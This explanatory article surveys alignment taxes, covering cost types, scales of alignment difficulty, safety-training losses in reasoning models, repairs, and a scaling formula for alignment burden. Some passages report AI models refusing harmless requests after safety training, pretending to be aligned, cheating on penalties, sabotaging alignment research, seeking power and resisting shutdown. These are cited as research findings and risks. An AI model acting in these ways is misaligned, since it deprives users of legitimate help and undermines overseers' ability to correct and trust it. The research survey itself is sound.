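# Kinds of alignment tax and which of them grow as alignment gets harder

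## What an alignment tax is, and what it means for it to grow with difficulty

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by making an AI system aligned, so that it reliably acts as its developers intend, instead of building the same system without that effort. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of the research forum LessWrong, counts added developer time, added computing and lost performance as well as money. For example, a company incurs an alignment tax when it holds back a finished model for a month of safety tests, or when safety training makes its model worse at mathematics.

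Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of safety training, the scores come from people's judgments of the model's answers. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

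The size of the tax depends on the baseline. Developers seldom build a system both with and without the safety work, so they usually compare the aligned model with the pretrained model it came from, which can make the tax look negative. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. On average, human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the same point about GPT-4, which is both more useful and better aligned than its pretrained version. But a pretrained model only continues text, and few customers want one. A company would do much of this training for commercial reasons alone, so these cases are weak evidence about the tax for safety work that customers do not ask for.

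If there is no alignment tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. For the cases in between, the LessWrong entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

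### Kinds of tax, and why competitors care

Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in some ability relative to the unaligned baseline. OpenAI saw such drops in question answering and translation when it trained the first InstructGPT, and removed most of them by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Leike proposed measuring this tax by the extra inference computing that the aligned model needs to catch up. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike wrote 40 percent, and a reader on LessWrong pointed out the slip.)

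A development tax covers researchers' time, compute for training and payments to human raters. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT it was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and he thought most of it would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The third kind, a time-to-deployment tax, is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022, with data and code to reuse, Leike estimated it at three months. He did not expect the saving to last, because at some point more capable models would need different techniques, especially for tasks whose results people struggle to judge.

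Technical papers tend to use "alignment tax" for lost ability alone, and until recently they did so without a formal definition. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, supplied one. Young treats a model's internal state as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that "safer" corresponds to one direction in that space and each ability to another. For a single ability, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle α between the two directions:

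τ = cos² α

At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and training can push the model towards safety without changing the ability. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and at zero degrees it is 1, where any change in safety also changes the ability. The largest safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged is √(1 − τ) times the largest gain possible when the ability is allowed to change, or about 87 percent at 60 degrees. Young also derives how the rate should change with model size. One part remains because the training data tie safety and the ability together, and another part shrinks as the model gains dimensions, provided the number of abilities grows more slowly. These results are theoretical and depend on the assumption about directions. They also assume the developer knows which direction is safe, so the formula leaves out the work of finding it.

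Competition is the main reason the size of the tax matters. Leike argued that where several companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily, even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he granted that the products also differed in other ways. The argument is weaker if a developer can limit the cost to a small share of tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one and handled 1 percent of equally sized tasks, the total cost would rise by only 9 percent. But the developer would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

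*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates an AI system's competitiveness into how well it performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. Which shortfall does the most damage depends on the kind of race. If the first AI to reach some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a project that delivers its system 100 days late loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead spreads through the economy over several decades, 100 days hardly matter, and performance and cost decide which systems prevail. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, the quality of each side's AI advisers matters more than their cost.

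The costs that developers and researchers have documented, most of them in 2025 and 2026, call for a finer division than either of these.

| Cost | What the developer gives up | Leike's kind | Kokotajlo's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | Ability on useful tasks | Performance | Performance |
| Training effort | Data, computing and labour needed to reach a safety target | Development | Cost |
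| Monitoring compute | Computing spent on checking the model's activity | No close match | Cost |
| Testing time | Time and labour spent gathering evidence that the model is safe | Development, time to deployment | Cost, date |
| Release delay | Sales while a finished model waits | Time to deployment | Date |
| Restricted abilities | Some uses or some customers | Performance | Performance |
| Research time | Years spent looking for a method that works | Development, time to deployment | Date |
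| Training pause | New models for as long as training stops | No close match | Date |

Monitoring fits Leike's scheme poorly because it is repeated every time a model is used, even if the model has lost no ability. A pause in training falls outside the scheme because Leike counts time only from when a pretrained model exists.

### How hard alignment might be

Alignment difficulty is the methods, effort and time needed to make a system of a given capability reliably act as intended. Nobody knows how difficult alignment is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew the possibilities as a line with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Computer scientists have worked on it for more than fifty years without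 an answer.

Olah's line has no unit. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to supply one by estimating the person-years behind each label, though the estimates are rough and AI models produced most of them. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, most of it boiler inspection. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP has taken perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 so far, and the post guesses an eventual total of 6,000 to 60,000, which is close to the steam engine and far below Apollo. Past Apollo, then, the line tracks how little money and extra staff help rather than the amount of work, because progress depends on an idea that few people are equipped to have. By the same method, AI safety research had used between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years by early 2026, and the post places the whole problem somewhere between the steam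 engine and Apollo.

Readers interpret even the easier labels differently. Some take "steam engine" to mean the total effort required, while others take it to mean the kind of safety problem involved. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* warns that an easy problem would still leave obvious ways to fail, so a low position on Olah's line doesn't mean the outcome will be good.

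*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) gives a more detailed scale. It ranks possible levels of difficulty by the technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI, meaning one powerful enough to change the world's course.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: models follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions by default |
| 2 | Careful RLHF |
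| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI adds feedback to that of human raters |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by AI systems that do research on it |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the model's internal processes for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
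| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

After level 3, a developer can no longer rely on a model's behaviour to judge it, because a model that performs perfectly under human review may have learned to produce whatever the reviewers approve of. Martin stresses that the levels rank difficulty without measuring the gaps between them, and he suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He placed the techniques in use in 2023 between levels 2 and 3.

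Success with current models does not settle where on such a scale the problem lies. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written first for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current models fairly well aligned but still considers the Apollo level quite possible, because developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. If alignment required only training away bad behaviour that people can readily detect, he would place it at the steam-engine level and expect developers to cope. People can detect such behaviour now because they can read what a model did and judge it. Once the work is beyond their understanding, they have no correct answer to train towards. Bad motives have also been easy to find, because models that pretended to be aligned wrote out their reasoning in plain words and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios.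 Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such motives better. He sees the greatest danger in reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence earns reward. This danger had barely arisen when he wrote the paper, but in early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe from it at 20 to 25 percent.

Critics answered Hubinger in the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* on the Alignment Forum. One argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, and that every aligned model can help supervise a successor only slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor, and that the gap between one model and the next keeps widening because capabilities grow exponentially. Another participant asked what unit made the growth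 exponential, since the logarithm of the same quantity grows linearly. The choice of unit matters because supervising each new model with the last one might take about the same effort every time if the gap stays constant, whereas a widening gap suggests that the effort rises with each generation.

Leike, now at Anthropic, accepts much of Hubinger's premise but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he grants that alignment is still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. But he reports that misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell markedly over six months of 2025, often after simple changes to training. He also thinks developers can leave aligning a superintelligence to an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the remaining work.

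More recent judgments are more pessimistic. Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He describes models that responded to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell took the most pessimistic position in October 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Informed opinion varies so widely that no single estimate of difficulty deserves much weight.

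### Difficulty, capability and the safety target

A company's spending on safety can double for different reasons. Its new model may be more capable than the last one. The company may have tightened its safety target (a stated test and the failure rate it will tolerate), say from one failure in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Or the problem may be harder than anyone supposed. People often confuse these reasons, but only the last concerns alignment difficulty.

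In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) plots the investment in safety that a dangerous technology requires against how capable the technology is. For some problems the curve levels off once somebody finds a solution, as happened when error-correcting codes dealt with noisy signals, while for others, such as computer security, it keeps climbing. Dividing safety investment by investment in capability gives a tax rate, and Cotton-Barratt considers the peak of that rate the most important number. A peak of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy for the world to pay, but if safety required a thousand times as much investment as capability, paying for it would take very serious coordination.

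This plot has a separate curve for each level of tolerated risk. The curves are close together for a well-understood technology, where extra safety mostly means adding backups, and far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt is fairly hopeful that extra effort could reduce the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) cites his view that political will for international coordination, with significant investment in safety work, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent.

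The required tax can therefore be written as T(c, s, d), where c is the model's capability, s is the strictness of the safety target and d is the difficulty of alignment. A tax grows with difficulty if T rises with d while c and s stay the same. Researchers cannot vary d in an experiment, because it has only one actual value.

Researchers can compare small models with large ones, or loose targets with strict ones, and most of the available data come from such comparisons. These data bear on difficulty only indirectly. If the effort needed to reach a fixed target rises quickly as models grow, that is some evidence that the problem is getting harder, but part of the rise may come from larger models costing more to train and run. Trends over time are even harder to interpret, because capability and the target change together. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026)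 observes that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that alignment is getting easier.

Martin notes that people who agree on how hard it is to align a given system may still disagree about how capable an aligned system has to be before it reduces the danger from all the others. Leike's hope depends on the required capability being modest. If a human-level AI researcher is enough, developers face the tax at a much lower value of c than if they must align a superintelligence directly.

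### Three scenarios and three shapes of cost

Difficulty has no agreed unit, so three reference points are more useful than a number. They follow the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the easy scenario, known training methods are enough and failures are visible. This corresponds roughly to Martin's levels 1 to 3. In the middle scenario, which covers levels 4 to 7, failures are hard to see and developers need new methods, which researchers can find within years. In the hard scenario, which covers levels 8 to 10, no workable method is in sight. This is a little broader than Anthropic's pessimistic case, which treats the problem as essentially unsolvable. A developer deciding what to do next year faces much the same alignment tax whether a solution is decades off or does not exist.

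An alignment tax is fixed if it is about the same in all three scenarios, gradual if it rises from one to the next but stays within what the developer can bear, and steep if it exceeds what the developer can bear or has no upper limit. Suppose a company can bear a delay of one year. A review that takes two weeks in every scenario is fixed. A testing programme that takes two weeks in the easy scenario, two months in the middle one and six months in the hard one is gradual. The search for a training method is steep if it takes a month in the easy scenario, takes five years in the middle one and never ends in the hard one.

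The line between gradual and steep depends on who pays and for what. Leike thought a 10 percent tax might ruin a company in a competitive market, but he also described a case where 1,000 percent would be bearable. If AI systems did the alignment research for each new model, and that research would cost 1 percent of the model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to 11 percent.

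These shapes describe the tax required to align a model, which can differ from what a company spends. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A company in such a scenario would see few failures, conclude that its ordinary training had worked, and record a small alignment tax for a model it had not aligned.

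## Lost performance: safety training and reasoning models

The performance penalty is the ability a model loses through safety training. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) before and after the training.

### InstructGPT and the effect of size

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. The reward was based on raters' judgments of answers to customers' requests, so nothing in the training protected skills that those requests seldom used.

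To mix in pretraining data, which repaired most of the damage, OpenAI added a third term to the quantity that training maximises:

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

The first term is the score for pleasing the raters. The second penalises answers that the starting model would have been unlikely to give, and the third keeps training the model on the kind of text it originally learned from. Adding the third term raised scores on every affected benchmark. They passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag but still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. That lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

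This training covered only part of what people now mean by safety. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT still carried out harmful instructions in most cases. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to be both helpful and harmless. They collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, applied RLHF to models of many sizes, and averaged the results on seven benchmarks.

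Small models performed worse after the training, and the paper describes these losses as severe alignment taxes. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after the training when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained a few worked examples. Part of the gain probably came from understanding better what kind of answer was wanted, since it disappeared when examples showed this to models without the training. Bai and colleagues suggested that the results also differed by size because large models are much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They warned that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

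Later work found the same pattern in creative writing, a skill that benchmarks usually miss. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how much more predictable models' stories are than human authors' stories. It defines the alignment tax as the part of this gap that appears only after a model has learned to follow instructions. In three model families, the tax shrank steadily as the models grew, while the gap for the pretrained versions hardly changed.

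### The safety tax in reasoning models

The finding that large models lose no performance did not hold for long. In late 2024 and early 2025, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to do this in an extra stage, often on mathematics and programming problems. This stage also weakens the refusals the model learned earlier, so the developer has to train for safety again.

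Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much this second round of safety training reduces performance. Their main test model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built from Alibaba's Qwen. They trained one copy on DirectRefusal, a set of harmful questions each paired with the same brief thought and a flat refusal, and another on SafeChain, where the model reasons at length before it answers. They trained each copy on 1,000 examples, repeated five times. On eight GPUs, training took about ten minutes for DirectRefusal and fifteen for SafeChain.

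The researchers measured ability by averaging scores on AIME24 (a mathematics competition), MATH500 and GPQA (doctoral-level science questions). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a separate model judge what share of the answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
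| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful. The AIME24 scores are rough because the benchmark has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 13 percent is a difference of eight correct answers. But the losses on the two larger benchmarks were also big. With DirectRefusal, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92 to 49 percent.

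The result varied between models. DirectRefusal took about 15 points off the GPQA scores of DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. SafeChain took only 1 point off DeepSeek32B's score but did little for its safety, reducing harmful answers from 51 to 42 percent. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so safety training can lower performance without making a model safer.

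Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their procedure was simpler than a real developer's. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model for harmlessness and better reasoning in the same final stage. The small loss on DeepSeek32B also suggested a way to avoid the trade-off. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they probably resembled DeepSeek32B's own writing, and the researchers guessed that familiar text does less damage.

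### Training on the model's own words

One fix is based directly on that guess. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite its safety training data before training on it. The developer starts with an existing set of harmful questions, each paired with safe reasoning and a refusal, and prompts the model to put the reasoning and then the refusal in its own words. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if it runs past 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or comments on the task instead of doing it. The developer then trains the model on the result in the usual way.

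The researchers tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the earlier study. Its average on four benchmarks was 57.8 percent before safety training, 18.5 after training on the original DirectRefusal and 48.7 after training on the rewritten version. Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss, while the average score on three tests of refusal fell from 99.5 to 96.3 percent. Training on STAR-1, a set of examples containing careful reasoning from a written safety policy, caused a smaller loss, and rewriting recovered only a fifth of it.

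Another experiment supports this explanation. Xie and colleagues kept the number of safety examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. As that share rose from zero to 100 percent, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent, and its answers became more like those it gave before safety training. The safety lesson was the same at every share, so most of the damage must have come from the wording of the examples.

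Performance did not fall in another test, in which the researchers froze the original model and trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten examples. The average score was 59.2 percent, slightly above the starting score, and the model scored 98.7 percent on the refusal tests. Training the same added weights on the original examples did not improve safety, which suggests that these settings were too gentle to teach a model anything in unfamiliar language. Nobody has shown that such light training would be enough for behaviour more complicated than refusing.

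Other studies published in 2026 point to the same cause. *ThinkSafe* (2026) observes that DirectRefusal bypasses reasoning entirely. It gives the model a thousand examples of answering without thinking, which helps explain why it did the most harm. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used no outside examples. Their model writes its own answers, and a frozen copy of it, with safety instructions in its prompt, corrects them token by token. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than fixed examples did at all five model sizes tested, with the largest gains in the smallest models. *EOPSA* (2026) found that about 8 percent of the tokens carry 80 percent of the signal in this kind of training. Much of the rest consists of style changes that are unrelated to safety but still distort the model's other abilities.

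### Removing the harmful part of each update

A second repair keeps the same examples but changes how the model learns from them. At each small step of training, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's millions or billions of weights to improve its score on the current examples. A step that improves safety may also change weights that other tasks depend on.

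Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, strip out the part of each step that interferes. Every few steps, the method calculates gradients on small samples of general material, with one sample for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. It turns them into a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one. It then subtracts from the safety gradient g whatever lies along those directions:

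g̃ = g − Σ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

Here ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ measures how far g points along uⱼ. Suppose a model had only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a single direction to protect, (1, 0). The method would keep (0, 4), shortening the step from length 5 to length 4 without changing the protected ability. Young's formula is based on the same geometry. The tax rate in this example is (3/5)² = 0.36, so √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 of the safety step remains.

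The guarantee holds only for very small steps and only for the abilities in the samples. When the researchers protected helpfulness alone, for example, the model still lost much of its accuracy on short factual questions. The method also can't help with losses from other causes listed in the paper, including poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary safety training reduced the score for following precise instructions from 64.3 to 57.3 percent, and the projected version brought it back to 63.0. On Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the projected version recovered less than a third of the loss. It also barely helped the Qwen model's robustness to deliberately confusing text, which fell from 77.6 to 69.5 percent and recovered only to 69.7. The projected version lost some of the safety gain as well, lowering the Qwen model's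 score on one refusal test from 90.5 to 87.4 percent. Its extra calculations lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

| Model and safety training | Test | Before | After ordinary training | After repaired training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | Average of four | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT (Xie and colleagues) | Average of four | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
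| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 (Xie and colleagues) | Average of four | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | Average of four | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | Following instructions | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 31% |

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *SAVeR²*, the newest repair. They use reinforcement learning, so the model practises on its own answers. They also mix in mathematics and programming problems, and project the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 45.9 to 47.4 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. They also trained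 the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Removing the projection lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by only one or two points on the two benchmarks reported, so most of the improvement over earlier methods must have come from the other ingredients.

Those averages leave out one large loss in performance, the refusal of harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model with the nearly intact scores refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5 percent before the training. Extra training on harmless requests reduced the figure to 22 percent but lowered safety by about three points. Xie and colleagues found the same problem with DirectRefusal, after which their model refused about half of such requests. Refusing a reasonable question is a loss of performance,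 just as answering it wrongly is, and this loss has proved harder to remove than the loss in mathematics.

### Alignment pretraining

All the repairs so far concern refusals and other responses to harmful requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied behavior closer to the failures that worry alignment researchers, such as seeking power, deceiving developers and resisting shutdown. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. In one version, about 1 percent of the data was synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well.

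The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary pretrained model picked the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, and the one that had read the extra documents did so 9 percent of the time. The improvement extended to scenarios that no document had covered, where the rates were 40 and 6 percent. It also persisted after both models had the same instruction and safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 34 and 9 percent.

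The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 percent when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47 percent when they appeared only near the end. Adding them only near the end kept most of the benefit. With the documents present throughout, the largest drops were 11 points each, on tests of physical common sense and easy science questions, while the ability to follow instructions did not change. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, which was too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs, so differences of two or four points may be partly chance.

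### What a lost point costs in computing

Lost benchmark points are hard to compare with money or time, so *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* converts them into the extra inference compute needed to recover the lost score. If the model has to run twice on every task to do so, the tax is 100 percent.

The repairs made a large difference for s1.1-7B on this measure. The model solved 81.4 percent of the MATH500 problems before safety training, 10.2 percent after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and 65.6 percent after training on the rewritten examples. If a model solves a share p of problems on one attempt, and attempts succeed or fail independently, then n attempts solve a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After ordinary training, the model would therefore need 16 attempts at each problem to get back to its old score, a tax of 1,500 percent. After training on the rewritten examples, two attempts would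 be enough, so the tax is at most 100 percent.

Both figures are too low for real use, because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again, and somebody has to pick out the correct answer from the attempts, which is easy in arithmetic but difficult in legal advice. If the training has removed an ability completely, no number of attempts will recover it, and the conversion gives an infinite tax. Even the repaired model would struggle to keep customers if, as Leike thought, a 10 percent tax could drive them away.

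### Whether the penalty grows with difficulty

For behaviour that people can see and judge, the performance penalty seems to stay nearly the same as alignment gets harder. The losses come largely from forgetting, which depends on the wording of the examples and on how the training changes the weights. Neither has much to do with how hard alignment is. Teaching s1.1-7B to refuse harmful requests would reduce its performance by the same amount even if aligning a superintelligence took a century. There is also some reason for optimism, because each time researchers have found a large loss since 2022, they have soon found ways to recover much of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the repairs available by then still left a slight loss. Most of the repairs from 2026 do too.

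Increasing model size reduces the performance lost to safety training less reliably than it seemed to in 2022. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the damage that DirectRefusal did to s1.1's mathematics performance but increased the damage to its science score from 14 points to 25. Comparing model sizes also shows only how the penalty changes with capability, not how it changes as alignment gets harder.

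We can learn little about the hard scenario from this evidence, because refusal is unusually easy to teach. Xie and colleagues raised their model's average on the refusal tests from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent with only ten examples. They infer that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a prompt to use it, and they describe the result as surface-level safety. Alignment pretraining deals with more serious failures, but its scenarios are single questions with two possible answers, and the models were too weak for tests of sabotage or of pretending to be aligned. In the hard scenario, nobody knows what training would produce an aligned model, so the performance penalty of that training can't be measured. The tax would first appear as time spent looking for a method.

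The penalty could grow more in the middle scenario, where a developer might have to correct many separate failures, each with its own round of training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the capability loss from such corrections as spread across the network and partly recoverable, and says that corrections sometimes improve capability instead. It did not test whether the losses accumulate. If they did, and each of twenty corrections removed half a percent of a model's remaining ability, the total loss would be almost 10 percent.

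The failures might also be harder to separate from useful skills. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without getting worse at algebra. But an AI that gathers too much influence while running a business, the danger Hubinger stresses, would use the same planning and persuasion that make it good at the job. In Young's terms, the angle between safety and ability would be small, so the projection method would have to discard most of every safety step to protect the skill. No experiment has yet measured that angle for anything like power-seeking, so a gradual rise in the tax is possible but unproven.

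Leike saw another way for small losses to build up. If developers use each generation of AI to align the next, they can tolerate a large penalty as long as it stays about the same. If it rises with each generation, weaker AIs will be working on harder problems, and the penalties will compound.

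## Training effort: what it takes to reach a fixed safety target

Safety training can take a lot of data, computing and labour even when it leaves a model's other abilities intact. Leike's concern about compounding applies to this effort too. If the effort grows faster than the budget from one generation to the next, the developer will eventually be unable to pay for it.

Training effort depends heavily on how strict the safety target is. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on different numbers of safety examples and measured how often it then gave unsafe answers.

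| Safety examples | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75 |
| 800 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 0.70 |
| 1,800 | 0.70 |

A target of 1 percent takes 1,000 examples here, and a target of 0.7 percent takes 1,600. The last 200 examples brought no improvement, so adding more examples of this kind may never achieve 0.5 percent. Comparing the training effort for two models therefore means little unless both have to meet the same target.

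### The burden formula

Jeremy Canale proposed a way to make such comparisons in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026. The alignment burden is the amount of a stated resource that a stated training method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Canale's hypothesis is that the burden for each kind of risk follows a power law:

B = aN^α

N stands for the model's capability, which Canale approximates by its number of parameters. The constant a sets the overall level of the burden, and the exponent α sets how fast it grows. (This α is not the angle in Young's formula.) Each risk has its own a and α, since one failure may become easier to correct as models grow while another becomes harder. Both values also depend on the training method and the test, so a better method can lower them.

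Canale gives three ways to measure the burden. A developer can count the distinct failures that a fixed search finds on a fixed budget, record the data or computing needed to reach the target, or measure the capability lost in reaching it, which is the performance penalty at a fixed level of safety. All three can mislead, because a weak search finds few failures in any model, a poor training method inflates the data or computing needed, and a narrow set of benchmarks misses lost abilities. A count of failures also omits the effort needed to fix each one. If the number of failures grows as N^0.7 and the effort per fix grows as N^0.5, the total effort grows as N^1.2.

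Whether a given exponent is affordable depends on how fast the budget grows. If the safety budget is proportional to N, the share of it that goes on the burden is

B / N = aN^(α − 1)

This share shrinks as the model grows if α is below 1, stays the same if α equals 1, and rises without limit if α is above 1, which Canale calls alignment debt. The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate. For example, when developers increase training text in proportion to model size, the computing they use grows roughly as N². If safety work received a constant fraction of that computing, it could keep up with any exponent below 2.

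To see what the exponents mean, suppose a company makes its model 100 times larger and its safety budget grows in proportion. A realistic starting point is 6 percent, the share of its research and development computing that Anthropic used for safety work during one week in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That figure includes interpretability and evaluation as well as training, so the last column below is only an illustration.

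| Exponent | Burden multiplied by | Share of budget multiplied by | A 6 percent share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 6% |
| 1.15 | 200 | 2 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |

An exponent above 1 eventually exhausts any computing budget, but the model may have to grow enormously first. If the share starts at 6 percent, an exponent of 1.5 would use up all the computing once the model had grown about 280-fold, while an exponent of 1.15 would do so only after growth of about 140 million-fold. With the lower exponent, the burden would rise only gradually over the range of sizes that a developer is likely to build.

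### Robustness in small classifiers

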